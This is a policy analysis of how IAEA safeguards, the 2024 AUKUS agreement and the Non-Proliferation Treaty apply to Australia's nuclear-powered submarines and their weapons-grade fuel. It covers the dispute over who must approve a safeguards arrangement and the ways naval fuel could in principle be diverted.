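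A used reactor core is harder to account for than a new one. The amount of uranium-235 left in it depends on how hard the American navy has run the reactor, which is secret. Australia's initial figure would presumably rest on an American calculation that inspectors could not check by measuring the fuel. This problem originally applied to two of the three submarines, but now all three will have used cores.

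The submarines may not arrive on time. The Centre notes that the United States builds 1.2 to 1.3 Virginia-class submarines a year, while the US Navy says it needs 2.33 to supply both itself and Australia. In November 2026 an independent inquiry, whose five commissioners included a former head of the Australian Defence Force, urged the Australian government to abandon the submarine plan and judged the delivery schedule "most likely" unachievable, according to Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov't to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026).

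Later that month the defence minister, Richard Marles, criticised the US Congressional Budget Office for reporting that AUKUS would reduce the number of attack submarines, according to Reuters' *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments* (2026). The inquiry has no official standing, and government policy has not changed. In late October Marles was still promising delivery of the submarines from the early 2030s, according to The Jakarta Post's *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says* (2026).

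### Sealed reactors

Australia will receive the fuel inside "complete, welded Power Units", under a treaty that the three governments signed in Washington on 5 August 2024 (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, 2024). A power unit is the apparatus that contains the chain reaction. If the supplier welds it shut with the fuel inside, nobody in Australia should ever need to handle the fuel, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to cut the unit open.

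A Virginia-class boat will arrive with its power unit installed and running. For the SSN-AUKUS, Britain or the United States will deliver a finished power unit to Australia, where a shipyard will fit it into a new hull. The sealed unit, full of fresh fuel, could therefore be in the yard, perhaps for a long time, before there is a working submarine for it to power. Since the drafters of paragraph 14 counted storage as peaceful, the unit should stay under ordinary safeguards until then. Safeguards matter more here than for a second-hand boat because the fuel is unirradiated.

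The agreement does not specify how enriched the fuel will be. The best guide is Rauf's figures for American and British naval fuel, about 93 per cent and above. The clause on price also suggests highly enriched fuel. Australia will pay the fair market price of comparable enriched uranium, but Britain and the United States will jointly set the price of any type that has no commercial market. That provision would suit weapons-grade uranium, which has practically no market, rather than power-station fuel, which has a large one.

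The agreement does not forbid refuelling either, but the reactor cores are meant to last the life of the boat and should not need it. Australia has also promised not to make the fuel that a replacement core would require.

### What Australia has promised

That promise is one of several in Article VI of the 2024 agreement. Australia may not enrich uranium, produce nuclear fuel or reprocess spent fuel for naval propulsion. Its submarines may run only on fuel supplied by Britain or the United States under the agreement, unless all three governments decide otherwise in writing. Australia may not enrich or reprocess the supplied fuel for any purpose, or alter it in any other way without the written consent of both suppliers. It may not use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive, or for research on one. Its nuclear-powered submarines may carry only conventional weapons.

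The agreement also bars all parties, including the suppliers, from using it to share information that is important for designing or running an enrichment or reprocessing plant. This partly addresses the worry that a country could learn how to make bomb material through a submarine programme. Australia will learn how to operate and maintain a naval reactor, but it should not learn how to make the fuel.

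The agreement's general ban on enrichment applies only to enrichment for naval propulsion, so it would not prevent Australia from enriching its own uranium for power stations. A plant built for that purpose would be under the ordinary safeguards for civilian plants, and its product could not go into a submarine without the written agreement of all three governments.

These promises go well beyond paragraph 14, which would let a state make its own naval fuel. They also address the gap that Rockwood identified in the export rules, because Australia may not pass the submarines or their fuel to any other country unless the partners agree in writing. But Australia made its promises to Britain and the United States, which can release it from them by amending the agreement. The IAEA is not a party to the agreement and would have no say in an amendment.

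### Who keeps the spent fuel?

Under the agreement, Australia will buy the fuel and own it. It must also manage, store and dispose of the spent fuel and all the radioactive waste from running, maintaining and scrapping the boats. Neither supplier has committed to taking any of it back. All three governments must agree in advance on where Australia stores the fuel.

The first Virginia-class boat would retire in about 2055, based on the Centre's estimate of 23 years' service. Australia would then have a used core that probably still contained highly enriched uranium, which it could not reprocess and would have to guard indefinitely. If the suppliers took the cores back, the fuel would go to a country that already has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA would have no used cores to monitor in Australia. As things stand, the agency will have to inspect Australia's spent naval fuel for as long as it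 remains usable, and it will not be allowed to examine a core fully when it first encounters it.

The agreement expires at the end of 2075, when some of the later SSN-AUKUS boats could still be at sea, but Australia remains bound by its promises on explosives, enrichment, storage and safeguards for as long as the fuel lasts.

### What the agreement requires on safeguards

Britain and the United States may not transfer any nuclear material to Australia under the agreement until Australia has an Article 14 arrangement and any necessary detailed procedures in place. This is stricter than paragraph 14, which would allow the fuel into the country before then but keep it under ordinary safeguards.

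The same article gives the suppliers considerable influence over the arrangement. Australia must consult them while it negotiates. Before it concludes the arrangement, all three countries must agree that the terms protect secret information, do not unduly hamper the use of the submarines, and meet "the highest nonproliferation standard". Only Australia negotiates with the IAEA, but it cannot accept terms that the United States or the United Kingdom rejects, so it could not decide on its own to let inspectors see more of the reactor than the US Navy would like.

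The hardest conflict in the agreement concerns the fuel's composition, which the IAEA is entitled to know and a navy may classify. The parties must protect naval nuclear propulsion information from disclosure to the IAEA, and they define it broadly, including information on the design, arrangement, manufacture, operation or maintenance of naval reactors. They must also make sure that Australia can give the IAEA the "other information and access" it needs. The agreement does not settle which duty prevails and leaves the parties to work out written procedures before they give the IAEA anything.

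If any of the three partners learns that the IAEA is not applying safeguards or the Article 14 arrangement, for whatever reason, they must immediately set up a substitute that gives equivalent assurance. Suppliers often want such a clause in case an international inspectorate fails. The substitute inspectors would probably come from Australia's allies, so other countries might not consider their assurances equivalent.

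### What would end the cooperation?

Britain and the United States may stop cooperating and demand the return of the reactors and fuel, including any plutonium produced in them, if Australia materially breaches the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards agreements or the Article 14 arrangement, withdraws from any of these, or detonates a nuclear device. They do not need a finding by the IAEA to do so, because the agreement allows the three governments to resolve disputes only by consulting one another.

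It would be hard to recover a submarine from a government that had decided to build a bomb. The threat of losing spare parts, technical help and future boats is probably the stronger restraint, and it would take effect long before anyone tried to take back a reactor.

Cooperation could also end without any misconduct by Australia. A supplier may transfer reactors and fuel only if it judges that doing so will promote its own defence and not put it at unreasonable risk, so an American government could decide to keep its submarines. Any party may leave the agreement with one year's notice. When a party leaves or commits a material breach, each other party may demand the return or destruction of what it supplied. On that wording, the United States could not reclaim a submarine it had already sold merely by leaving the agreement.

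A separate treaty between Australia and Britain, the Geelong Treaty, covers their joint work on the SSN-AUKUS. It came into force in December 2025, and both governments say that everything they do under it must respect the 2024 agreement, according to the Australian mission's statement on *Agenda item 10* (2026).

### The talks with the IAEA

Australia and the IAEA are still negotiating the terms of an Article 14 arrangement, and neither has published a draft. They agree that Australia needs one, and that Grossi will send it to the Board "for appropriate action" once it is ready.

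Grossi has reported to the Board on the programme four times, in September 2022, May 2023, November 2024 and November 2025. The first report came before the partners had chosen their submarines, so there was little for the agency to inspect. In March 2023, when the partners announced their choice, Australia submitted preliminary design information for the new facilities it planned. In May, inspectors checked that information at the proposed construction yard and made a technical visit to the naval base where Australia will maintain the submarines. Australia had offered the base visit voluntarily.

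The November 2024 report said that Australia had updated its declaration under the Additional Protocol in May and August. In October, after informing the IAEA, Australia announced a second maintenance centre, at the Henderson shipyard in Western Australia, and sent revised design information. The agency was studying satellite images, visiting relevant places under the Additional Protocol, and collecting environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear material. Australia had no naval fuel at the time, but inspectors will be able to compare later samples with these.

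The same report is relevant to the old dispute over whether military fuel enters safeguards at all. The IAEA wrote that the importing state must give the usual notice of the transfer, including the material's expected quantity and composition, before the material can come under an Article 14 arrangement. The Secretariat therefore treats imported naval fuel as subject to the safeguards agreement from the start. Rockwood takes the same position, and Australia has accepted that all the relevant provisions of its agreement apply.

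In 2024 Australia and the IAEA were still discussing most of the questions that paragraph 14 leaves open. They had to decide in what circumstances the arrangement would apply, how long it would last, and when ordinary safeguards would return. They were also discussing what the agency could verify before the fuel entered the arrangement, what monitoring might continue afterwards, and which further measures Australia would offer voluntarily.

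A more technical subject was the structure of the material balance area, the accounting zone to which the fuel would belong. If a single zone covered a submarine's base, the maintenance yard and the open sea, the fuel could move between them without appearing as a transfer in the accounts. Separate zones would create a record of each movement, which would help inspectors but might reveal more to outsiders about where the submarines were. The two sides also had to define the facility and the site around it. The site's boundary matters because the Additional Protocol lets inspectors request access to any place within it.

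By November 2025 the AUKUS partners had added "safeguards by design", which means planning for inspection while a facility is being designed, when it is cheap to leave room for a camera or a measuring instrument. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) welcomed the fact that Australia had supplied the information its agreements required. The partners told the Board that the highest standard did not mean a single model for every country, because naval programmes differ too much.

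The partners' updates in 2026 show little sign of progress. In March they listed the same topics as in November. In June they reported that further talks had taken place in Australia in March, and again named the material balance area, the facility and the site, according to the Australian mission's statement on *Agenda item 11* (2026). The talks are confidential, so they may have progressed even though the list has not changed, but outsiders have no evidence that Australia and the IAEA have settled any of these topics.

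The partners have been more definite about the result they expect, saying that at every stage of a submarine's life the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear material or activities. These are the agency's ordinary objectives for a country with an Additional Protocol, so the partners are promising that the exemption will not weaken the conclusions inspectors can draw. They have not explained how inspectors would confirm that material in a reactor they may not examine has not been diverted.

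The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) still described the arrangement as one that Australia and the IAEA Secretariat had yet to agree on. Britain was replying for all three AUKUS partners to China, which objects to the whole transfer and puts its own AUKUS item on the Board's agenda. That item and a separate one on Australia's naval propulsion were both on the agenda again for the session of 18 to 20 November, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026).

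Australia needs the arrangement by 2032 for its first submarine to arrive on schedule, but may need it sooner. The ban on transfers before it is in place covers uranium in any form and most other radioactive material from reactors, so even a small shipment for training or testing under the 2024 agreement would have to wait.

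## Does the AUKUS transfer comply with the treaty, and who must approve the arrangement?

The transfer appears to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because no article forbids a nuclear-weapon state from supplying uranium for another country's submarine reactors. China, the most persistent critic of AUKUS, bases its objections mainly on the treaty's purpose. It is less clear who must approve Australia's arrangement, because paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency" without specifying whether that means the IAEA's Secretariat, its Board of Governors or all its members.

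### May Britain and the United States supply the fuel?

In Article I of the treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices to anyone, and not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such devices, and not to seek help in making them. A reactor core is not an explosive device, even if it is fuelled with weapons-grade uranium, so transferring one does not in itself breach either article.

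The treaty's next article assumes that members will trade in enriched uranium, and it sets no upper limit on enrichment. The United States has sent HEU to research reactors in dozens of countries. Both facts weaken the objection that anyone who supplies uranium is assisting "in any way" because getting it is the hardest part of making a bomb. Article I would probably apply if Britain or the United States knew that Australia wanted the fuel for a bomb. Britain's ambassador to the IAEA denied this on behalf of all three partners in September 2025, saying, in words that follow Article I closely, that neither supplier would give Australia any "assistance, encouragement or inducement" to acquire nuclear weapons (Kitsell 2025, *Nuclear safeguards*).

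Article III.2 bars members from providing nuclear material, or specialised equipment for making or using it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state "for peaceful purposes" unless the material will be under safeguards. Read literally, the rule does not cover fuel for a military submarine, because that is not a peaceful purpose. The result is perverse, since a supplier must ensure that inspectors can check the fuel for a university's research reactor but has no such duty for a warship's fuel.

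Article III.2 puts a condition on supply "for peaceful purposes" and does not address military supply, so its grammar does not support the argument, which an opponent of the transfer might make, that the treaty allows only peaceful supply. The negotiators could have written an outright ban, as they did in Article I. There is also a partial precedent in the Soviet Union's 1988 lease of a nuclear-powered submarine to India. The Soviet Union was a member of the treaty, and India is a non-nuclear-weapon state by the treaty's definition, although it never joined. But India had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the lease did not test paragraph 14.

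The partners do not claim that military fuel is exempt from safeguards. In March 2025 Kitsell told the Board, in an earlier statement also called *Nuclear safeguards* (2025), that the treaty does not prohibit transfers at any enrichment level, provided they are consistent with "any relevant safeguards obligations". By September 2026 the partners were saying that the treaty "permits" such transfers if they are not for nuclear weapons, according to the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. "Permits" is a little generous because no article expressly permits them, but states may do what no rule forbids. The safeguards obligation comes from Australia's own agreement with the IAEA, which Rockwood and the Secretariat read as placing the fuel under safeguards on import.

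Rauf has questioned whether paragraph 14 is valid. China held a workshop on AUKUS in Vienna in May 2023, and at its request the IAEA sent a summary to all IAEA members in *Communication dated 1 June 2023 received from the Permanent Mission* (2023). In slides attached to the summary, Rauf asks whether the committee that drafted the model agreement exceeded its mandate, because Article III.1 of the treaty does not mention suspending safeguards. If the committee did exceed its mandate, Australia would have no exemption to use. But Article III.1 requires safeguards only on material in peaceful activities, so paragraph 14 waives nothing the treaty requires, as long as the state is actually using the material in a submarine.

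### Does the transfer defeat the treaty's purpose?

China's official argument is broader. In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, Shen (2026), China's ambassador, told the treaty's review conference in May 2026 that the transfer "clearly contravenes the object and purpose of the Treaty". Shen stressed that nuclear-weapon states had never before given submarine reactors and a large amount of weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and the transfer would put material good enough for a bomb in a country without one, inside reactors that inspectors may not examine.

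The partners reply that the transfer respects both "the letter and spirit" of the treaty, because its drafters foresaw naval propulsion. The history supports them on this. Lawyers can use a treaty's purpose to choose between two possible meanings of its words, but not to add a ban that the negotiators left out, especially when several of them wanted to keep naval reactors lawful.

China's 2023 summary makes the narrower point that a transfer from a nuclear-weapon state to a non-nuclear-weapon state is "neither clear nor present" in Article 14. The article does not mention imported fuel, but it requires a state to report any exports of unsafeguarded military material, so the drafters evidently expected some of this material to cross borders.

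The treaty's purpose is more useful for deciding what terms Australia should accept. Carlson relied on it to argue that military fuel cannot bypass safeguards entirely, even if the wording of Article III.2 allows it. In its opening statement to the 2026 conference, Indonesia called naval propulsion "a test case" for verification and asked for a transparent arrangement in line with the treaty's object and purpose. That would be a reason for strict terms, whereas China uses the treaty's purpose to condemn the transfer itself.

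The 2023 workshop also produced a good test for any arrangement, which is whether it would still be acceptable if the names of the countries were changed. Many governments that trust Australia would object to the same terms for a country they trusted less. The test is hard to dismiss because the treaty gives every non-nuclear-weapon state the same freedom to use naval reactors. But it cannot show that the transfer is illegal, because the terms could be strict enough to pass.

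### Does the South Pacific nuclear-free zone forbid it?

Australia is a party to the Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone in 1986. China held another workshop in April 2025, and the IAEA circulated its summary in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The summary includes a question about how AUKUS will affect this zone and a similar one in Southeast Asia under the Treaty of Bangkok, but no allegation that either treaty has been breached.

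The South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty bans members from making, acquiring, possessing or testing nuclear explosive devices, and from letting anyone station them on their territory. Despite the zone's name, the ban does not cover reactors. The treaty requires safeguards under the IAEA's model agreement or an equivalent, so they include paragraph 14. Each member can also decide whether to let foreign ships visit, which covers the American and British submarines at HMAS Stirling as long as they carry no nuclear weapons. If one did, its legality would depend on whether a long rotation still counted as a visit or had become stationing.

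The Treaty of Rarotonga forbids members to dump radioactive waste at sea in the zone, so Australia could not sink a retired reactor there, but Australia plans to store its spent fuel in any case. Australia does not belong to the Southeast Asian zone, whose treaty is also mainly about weapons. Pacific governments may still object on political grounds that nuclear submarines go against the spirit of a nuclear-free zone.

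### Who is "the Agency"?

China's strongest legal argument is about procedure. According to the 2023 summary, "the Agency" in paragraph 14 means the member states and the IAEA's governing bodies, including the Board, and they should discuss and approve any arrangement. Shen went further in 2026 and asked for an intergovernmental process open to every IAEA member, with decisions by consensus.

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement requires the consent of "the Agency" but does not specify which part of the organisation must give it. "The Agency" here means the whole organisation, because the drafters wrote "the Board" when they meant the Board. They used both terms in one provision, which allows the Board to find that "the Agency" is unable to verify that there has been no diversion.

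Some participants in the 2025 workshop argued that the Secretariat can act without the Board's approval because the Board already authorises the Director General to conclude and carry out each country's safeguards agreement. The Secretariat also routinely negotiates subsidiary arrangements, the technical details for individual plants, without taking each one to the Board. Other participants noted that these arrangements normally follow an approved model, and none exists for submarines. The comparison with subsidiary arrangements therefore supports the Secretariat's power to negotiate more than it supports bypassing the Board.

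The drafting history is evidence against requiring Board approval, because the committee dropped that requirement from the Director General's first draft. But for years the IAEA's glossary stated that any arrangement would go to the Board "for prior approval". In the 2022 edition, published after the AUKUS announcement, the agency changed this to "will be reported" to the Board. The timing made critics suspicious, though the new wording is closer to what the committee decided.

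Workshop participants pointed out that the glossary is only technical guidance and has no legal force, which is true of both the old wording and the new. Some governments object to giving it any weight. At the 2026 conference, Brazil and the Arab Group, represented by Egypt, refused to accept glossary language that member states had not agreed, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). They were discussing the Additional Protocol, but the same objection would apply to the entry on naval fuel.

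China's demand for consensus has a basis in the IAEA's practice. A committee open to all members drafted the model safeguards agreement, and members also held open consultations before the Board adopted the model Additional Protocol. Participants in the 2023 workshop could hardly recall the Board adopting a basic safeguards document by a vote. But those documents set general rules for many countries, while Australia's arrangement will legally bind only Australia and the IAEA. If the decision required consensus, any of the agency's roughly 180 members, including China, could block it, and the drafters of paragraph 14 wanted to prevent that kind of veto.

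China's reading of "the Agency" would also limit China's own objections. If the term includes the Board and the member states, paragraph 14's ban on judging the military activity itself applies to them too. They could examine whether the reporting and verification are good enough, but they could not refuse an arrangement on the grounds that Australia should not have nuclear submarines.

As a compromise, the Board could agree on general principles for naval arrangements while the Secretariat negotiates with Australia. Participants in the 2025 workshop suggested an open-ended working group or a special committee, though some feared it would become politicised. There is a good case for discussing the principles openly, since other countries will probably treat Australia's terms as a precedent. However, opponents could use such a committee to delay the arrangement indefinitely.

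### What could "appropriate action" mean?

The partners have said repeatedly that Grossi will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", a phrase that dates from the Secretariat's 1978 reply to Australia and leaves the Board several choices. Kitsell promised that the Board would "certainly not be bypassed", but the partners have not said that they need its approval.

| Board's decision | What would follow | Main difficulty |
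|---|---|---|
| Take note of the arrangement | The terms stand as negotiated | Critics could say that governments never endorsed them |
| Approve it | The terms gain political support | Other states might then expect to need approval too |
| Ask for changes | The Secretariat and Australia negotiate again | Australia would need its suppliers' consent to new terms |
| Reject it | Safeguards stay in place, so Britain and the United States may not deliver the fuel | Opposition to the submarines is not a lawful ground |

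According to the 2025 summary, workshop participants generally agreed that the Board has the final say. Some added that the Secretariat can only report to the Board, not tell it what to do. The Board's final say has a good legal basis outside paragraph 14, because the IAEA's Statute puts the Director General under the Board's authority and control. The Board could presumably tell Grossi not to conclude an arrangement it considered too weak. This would need only a simple majority of those voting, since the Statute requires two-thirds only for certain subjects, such as the budget.

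A formal right to decide might not give the Board much practical influence, because it would see the terms only after Australia, the Secretariat and the two suppliers had settled them. Some workshop participants thought the Board should then judge the arrangement as a whole rather than renegotiate parts of it in a meeting. Others said that governments could not decide without enough information, and much of what they might want to know about the fuel is classified. The Secretariat could help by publishing a general account, based on open sources, of possible safeguards for submarines, as one workshop proposal suggested.

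If the disagreement continued, China could not take Australia to arbitration, because only the state concerned and the IAEA can use the dispute procedures in a safeguards agreement. The Board or the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. The court could clarify what "the Agency" means, but that might take years, and Australia hopes to receive its first submarine in 2032.

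### Why do the partners call China's agenda item interference?

China has kept AUKUS on the IAEA's agenda since November 2021 by proposing the item again for each meeting. The item covers both the transfer of nuclear material and the safeguards on it. In the 2025 IAEA circular, China counted 17 appearances of the item at meetings of the Board and the General Conference by April 2025. Kitsell said in March 2025 that the Board had never adopted AUKUS as a standing item and that most of the Board opposed doing so, although the item is often called one.

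The partners object to the item itself as well as to what China says under it. They argue that it implies Australia is breaking its obligations, though nobody has found a breach. They also say that every state has a right to discuss its safeguards with the IAEA directly and in confidence. In their view, letting other governments intervene in those talks would politicize the agency's technical work and expose any member to the same treatment. In September 2026 they added that the item takes up the Board's time and money and undermines Grossi's independence.

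The confidentiality argument is reasonable for the details of a reactor or a naval base, because a government would be less willing to discuss these with inspectors if its rivals could demand to join in. But the Board can debate who should approve an arrangement, or what every arrangement should contain, without seeing any secrets. The Board is also political by design, so a debate there does not in itself compromise the Secretariat's technical judgement.

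The partners do accept some discussion of the subject at the Board. They give an update at every regular meeting under "any other business". They also welcome Director General Grossi's own reports, which the Board has discussed under a separate item on Australia's naval propulsion, according to Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna. In June 2026 the mission said Grossi should put naval programmes on the agenda "as he judges appropriate". The dispute is therefore largely about who decides when the Board discusses AUKUS and whether China's agenda item puts Australia under suspicion.

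### What have other governments said?

Indonesia has done the most to make naval propulsion a subject for all parties to the treaty. Its working paper for the 2022 review conference, *Nuclear naval propulsion*, called the matter "a unique case" and put the high enrichment of naval fuel first among its concerns. In July 2024, Indonesia brought together governments with different views at a side event in Geneva. According to Delaflora Cassol and Revill (2025), in *Strengthening NPT Safeguards Regime Naval Nuclear Propulsion Development*, it invited the IAEA and the countries that had submitted papers on the subject in 2022, including those developing nuclear submarines.

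At the 2026 conference, Indonesia asked members to ensure that no arrangement weakened safeguards, increased the risk of diversion or worsened safety and security. It submitted another working paper calling for open dialogue and more transparency. Australia could accept most of this in principle, though more transparency may conflict with its duty to protect its suppliers' secrets.

Brazil has more to lose if China's view prevails. Brazil (2022) argued in a working paper that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone prohibits naval propulsion. It stressed that it will make its own low-enriched fuel, so the objection to transferring weapons-grade uranium does not apply to it. But Brazil is negotiating its special procedures directly with the IAEA, just as Australia is negotiating its arrangement, and requiring consensus among all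 members could hold up both. Brazil also says a state does not need an Additional Protocol to use nuclear propulsion, whereas Australia already has one and counts it among the assurances it offers.

Brazil and Argentina call naval propulsion a peaceful use. If it were, Article III.2 would apply to AUKUS, and Britain and the United States could supply the submarine fuel only if it was subject to safeguards. The partners avoid this requirement by treating propulsion as a military use that the treaty allows.

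Russia has sided with China politically. In a joint statement in February 2022, Presidents Putin and Xi said the submarine plan created serious risks of nuclear proliferation. Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre in Moscow, spoke at both of China's workshops, though in 2025 the speakers took part in a personal capacity. Russia's criticism of AUKUS is somewhat at odds with the Soviet submarine lease to India, though India, unlike Australia, was not a party to the treaty.

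### Naval propulsion at the review conferences

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working, and they try to agree on a final document by consensus. That document could set out a shared interpretation of the rules on naval fuel, but the 2022 and 2026 drafts mentioned the subject without settling any of the disputed questions.

Rauf's 2023 slides quote the 2022 conference's paragraph on naval propulsion. It said that naval propulsion was "of interest" to the treaty's members, that transparent and open dialogue was important, and that non-nuclear-weapon states pursuing it should deal with the IAEA openly. It did not mention enrichment, transfers or the Board. The conference failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine.

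Before the 2026 conference, the three AUKUS partners submitted a working paper on Australia's programme and Brazil submitted one on its own programme, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. China had already covered AUKUS in its papers for the preparatory meetings, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *NPT 2026 DRAFT OUTCOME DOCUMENT*, an unofficial comparison of the drafts, gives the naval paragraph from the 13 May revision. The paragraph is nearly the same as in 2022, except that members now noted the importance of "continued" dialogue and said that the countries concerned should "continue to engage" with the IAEA. The change slightly favours Australia and Brazil, because it implies that they are already doing what the conference wants.

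The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, revised the draft several more times, through a fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major reason was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on wording that criticised Iran, and that Iran refused it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, also attributes the deadlock to Iran. Naval propulsion did not cause the conference to fail, but the draft's text on it was so mild that adopting it would have changed very little.

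### Which objections are legal and which are political?

Critics of the transfer itself are mostly arguing for a rule that the treaty does not contain. They may be right that the treaty should ban giving weapons-grade uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states for military use. Such a ban would fit the treaty's aims well and close the gap in Article III.2. But an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other member then on the IAEA's Board, so either Britain or the United States could block it.

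The objections with a basis in the legal texts concern how Australia uses the exemption. One is that the fuel must not bypass safeguards as it enters Australia, which the partners already accept. Another is that the Secretariat cannot settle the arrangement privately, which the partners have only partly conceded by promising to send the arrangement to the Board. The Board can probably use its power over the Director General to stop an inadequate arrangement, even though paragraph 14 does not require its approval. Nothing in the text supports requiring every IAEA member to agree, or refusing the arrangement out of opposition to the submarines themselves.

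## How could exempt fuel reach a weapon, and how much is at stake?

How strict a submarine arrangement needs to be depends on what a dishonest government could do with the fuel. One Australian reactor core may hold 7 to 19 significant quantities of uranium-235, already enriched to weapons grade. But the core will sit in a welded unit inside a submarine's hull, so it would be a poor source of material for a secret bomb. A country that makes its own naval fuel could divert material more easily, mostly at its enrichment plant and fuel factory.

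### How much uranium is in a core?

The size of American and British cores is secret. According to Illawarra Greens (2023), a branch of an Australian political party, the Australian government refused in March 2023 to say how much weapons-grade uranium its Virginia-class boats would carry. The same statement gives an outside estimate of 200 kg by Ian Lowe, a radiation safety expert at Griffith University. Other outside estimates are 200 to 250 kg, from Rauf, and 200 to 500 kg, from Pearls and Irritations' *AUKUS infrastructure, part 5*, an article on an Australian opinion site.

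To convert them into significant quantities, multiply the weight by the enrichment and divide by 25 kg.

| Uranium in one core, at 93 per cent | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities | Eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 186 kg | about 7 | about 60 |
| 250 kg | 233 kg | about 9 | about 74 |
| 500 kg | 465 kg | about 19 | about 149 |

The figures in the last column are too high for the current plan, because three of Australia's eight boats will arrive with partly used cores. Reddie and Goldblum (2018) note in *All hands on deck* that a sophisticated bomb would need less uranium than a significant quantity. Even on the lowest estimate, a single fresh core holds enough uranium for several weapons.

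Low-enriched cores are heavier but contain much less material that a bomb-maker could use. Philippe (2014) estimates in *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that a typical 50-megawatt naval reactor needs 1,125 kg of uranium enriched to 7 per cent to run for 600 days at full power. That fuel contains 79 kg of uranium-235, about one significant quantity, which for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235. Using a fuel element that the Brazilian navy exhibited in 2013, Philippe calculates that Brazil's prototype core could hold about 2,700 kg of uranium.

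### Taking fuel before it enters a reactor

Fresh fuel is the most useful kind to steal, because it gives off little radiation and is quicker to turn into bomb parts than used fuel.

A country that makes its own fuel could divert some at several stages. Carlson lists the output of the enrichment plant, the stock waiting for the fuel factory and the material inside the factory. To get 25 kg of uranium-235 from a 465 kg core, the state would have to hide the loss of about one-nineteenth of the material. If inspectors measure everything that enters and leaves the factory, they should notice a loss that large at the next stocktaking.

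Inspectors may not be allowed to measure the uranium at the fuel factory. Hoppenbrouwers, in the European Leadership Network's *The non-proliferation considerations of nuclear-powered submarines* (2024), warns that a state could argue that safeguards do not apply to some of its naval fuel plants. If the IAEA accepted that argument for the factory, its accounts might never show that uranium was missing. The likelihood of this route therefore depends heavily on where the arrangement says the exemption begins.

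Sealed imported power units offer much less opportunity to steal fuel. In Australia, that opportunity will exist only while a unit for an SSN-AUKUS boat is waiting in the shipyard. A thief would have to hide the damage to the unit from inspectors and from the British and American suppliers, and the theft would be discovered at the latest when the empty reactor failed to start. These obstacles make this route very unlikely.

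### Opening a core in service

American and British submarines no longer have refuelling hatches. A shipyard has to cut through the hull and open the reactor to reach the fuel, then weld the hull back together so that it can withstand deep dives. Refuelling added eight to ten months to a long overhaul, according to a US naval report cited in *The Feasibility of Ending HEU Fuel Use in the U.S. Navy* (Philippe and von Hippel, 2016). Carlson expects outsiders to notice work on this scale, and considers diversion from a sealed core a low risk, though one that can't be ruled out entirely.

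A long stay in dock does not prove diversion, however. Philippe and von Hippel also describe a Virginia-class submarine that had spent two years in dry dock because of a faulty weld in piping near its reactor. A dishonest navy could claim to be making a similar repair and say the work was too secret for inspectors to watch. Hoppenbrouwers lists this kind of excuse first among the diversion risks, because it could give the state a head start.

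The state would then have to move highly radioactive fuel to a hidden plant, strip off its cladding and separate the uranium chemically. That takes shielded containers and hot cells, which are thick-walled rooms where people handle radioactive material by remote control. The Additional Protocol covers both, so inspectors in Australia could look for them. Once the IAEA's conversion time of one to three months for irradiated HEU is included, the government would probably have to hide the operation for most of a year, with a submarine out of service throughout.

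Hatches make removing the fuel much quicker. The French submarine *Améthyste* took five days to unload and reload its fuel in 2005, according to Philippe and von Hippel. Carlson suggests that a navy could then hide the removal by replacing the HEU with low-enriched fuel, running the submarine on its auxiliary diesel engine so that it still went to sea, or passing off one submarine as another.

These tricks would mainly help a country whose submarines had hatches and ran on HEU it had produced itself, and no non-nuclear-weapon state has such a submarine. If the fuel were low-enriched, the state would still need to enrich it further or extract its plutonium. Carlson points out that a country able to produce low-enriched fuel could make HEU more easily than it could reprocess spent fuel for plutonium.

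### Keeping the spent fuel

Carlson's favourable view of AUKUS in 2021 rested partly on the expectation that used cores would go back to the supplier. Under the 2024 agreement Australia must keep them, so spent fuel is a larger concern than Carlson assumed. In *How to Solve the AUKUS Nuclear Submarine Deal’s Nuclear Fuel Problem* (2023), James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had urged Australia to push to be relieved of managing the spent fuel.

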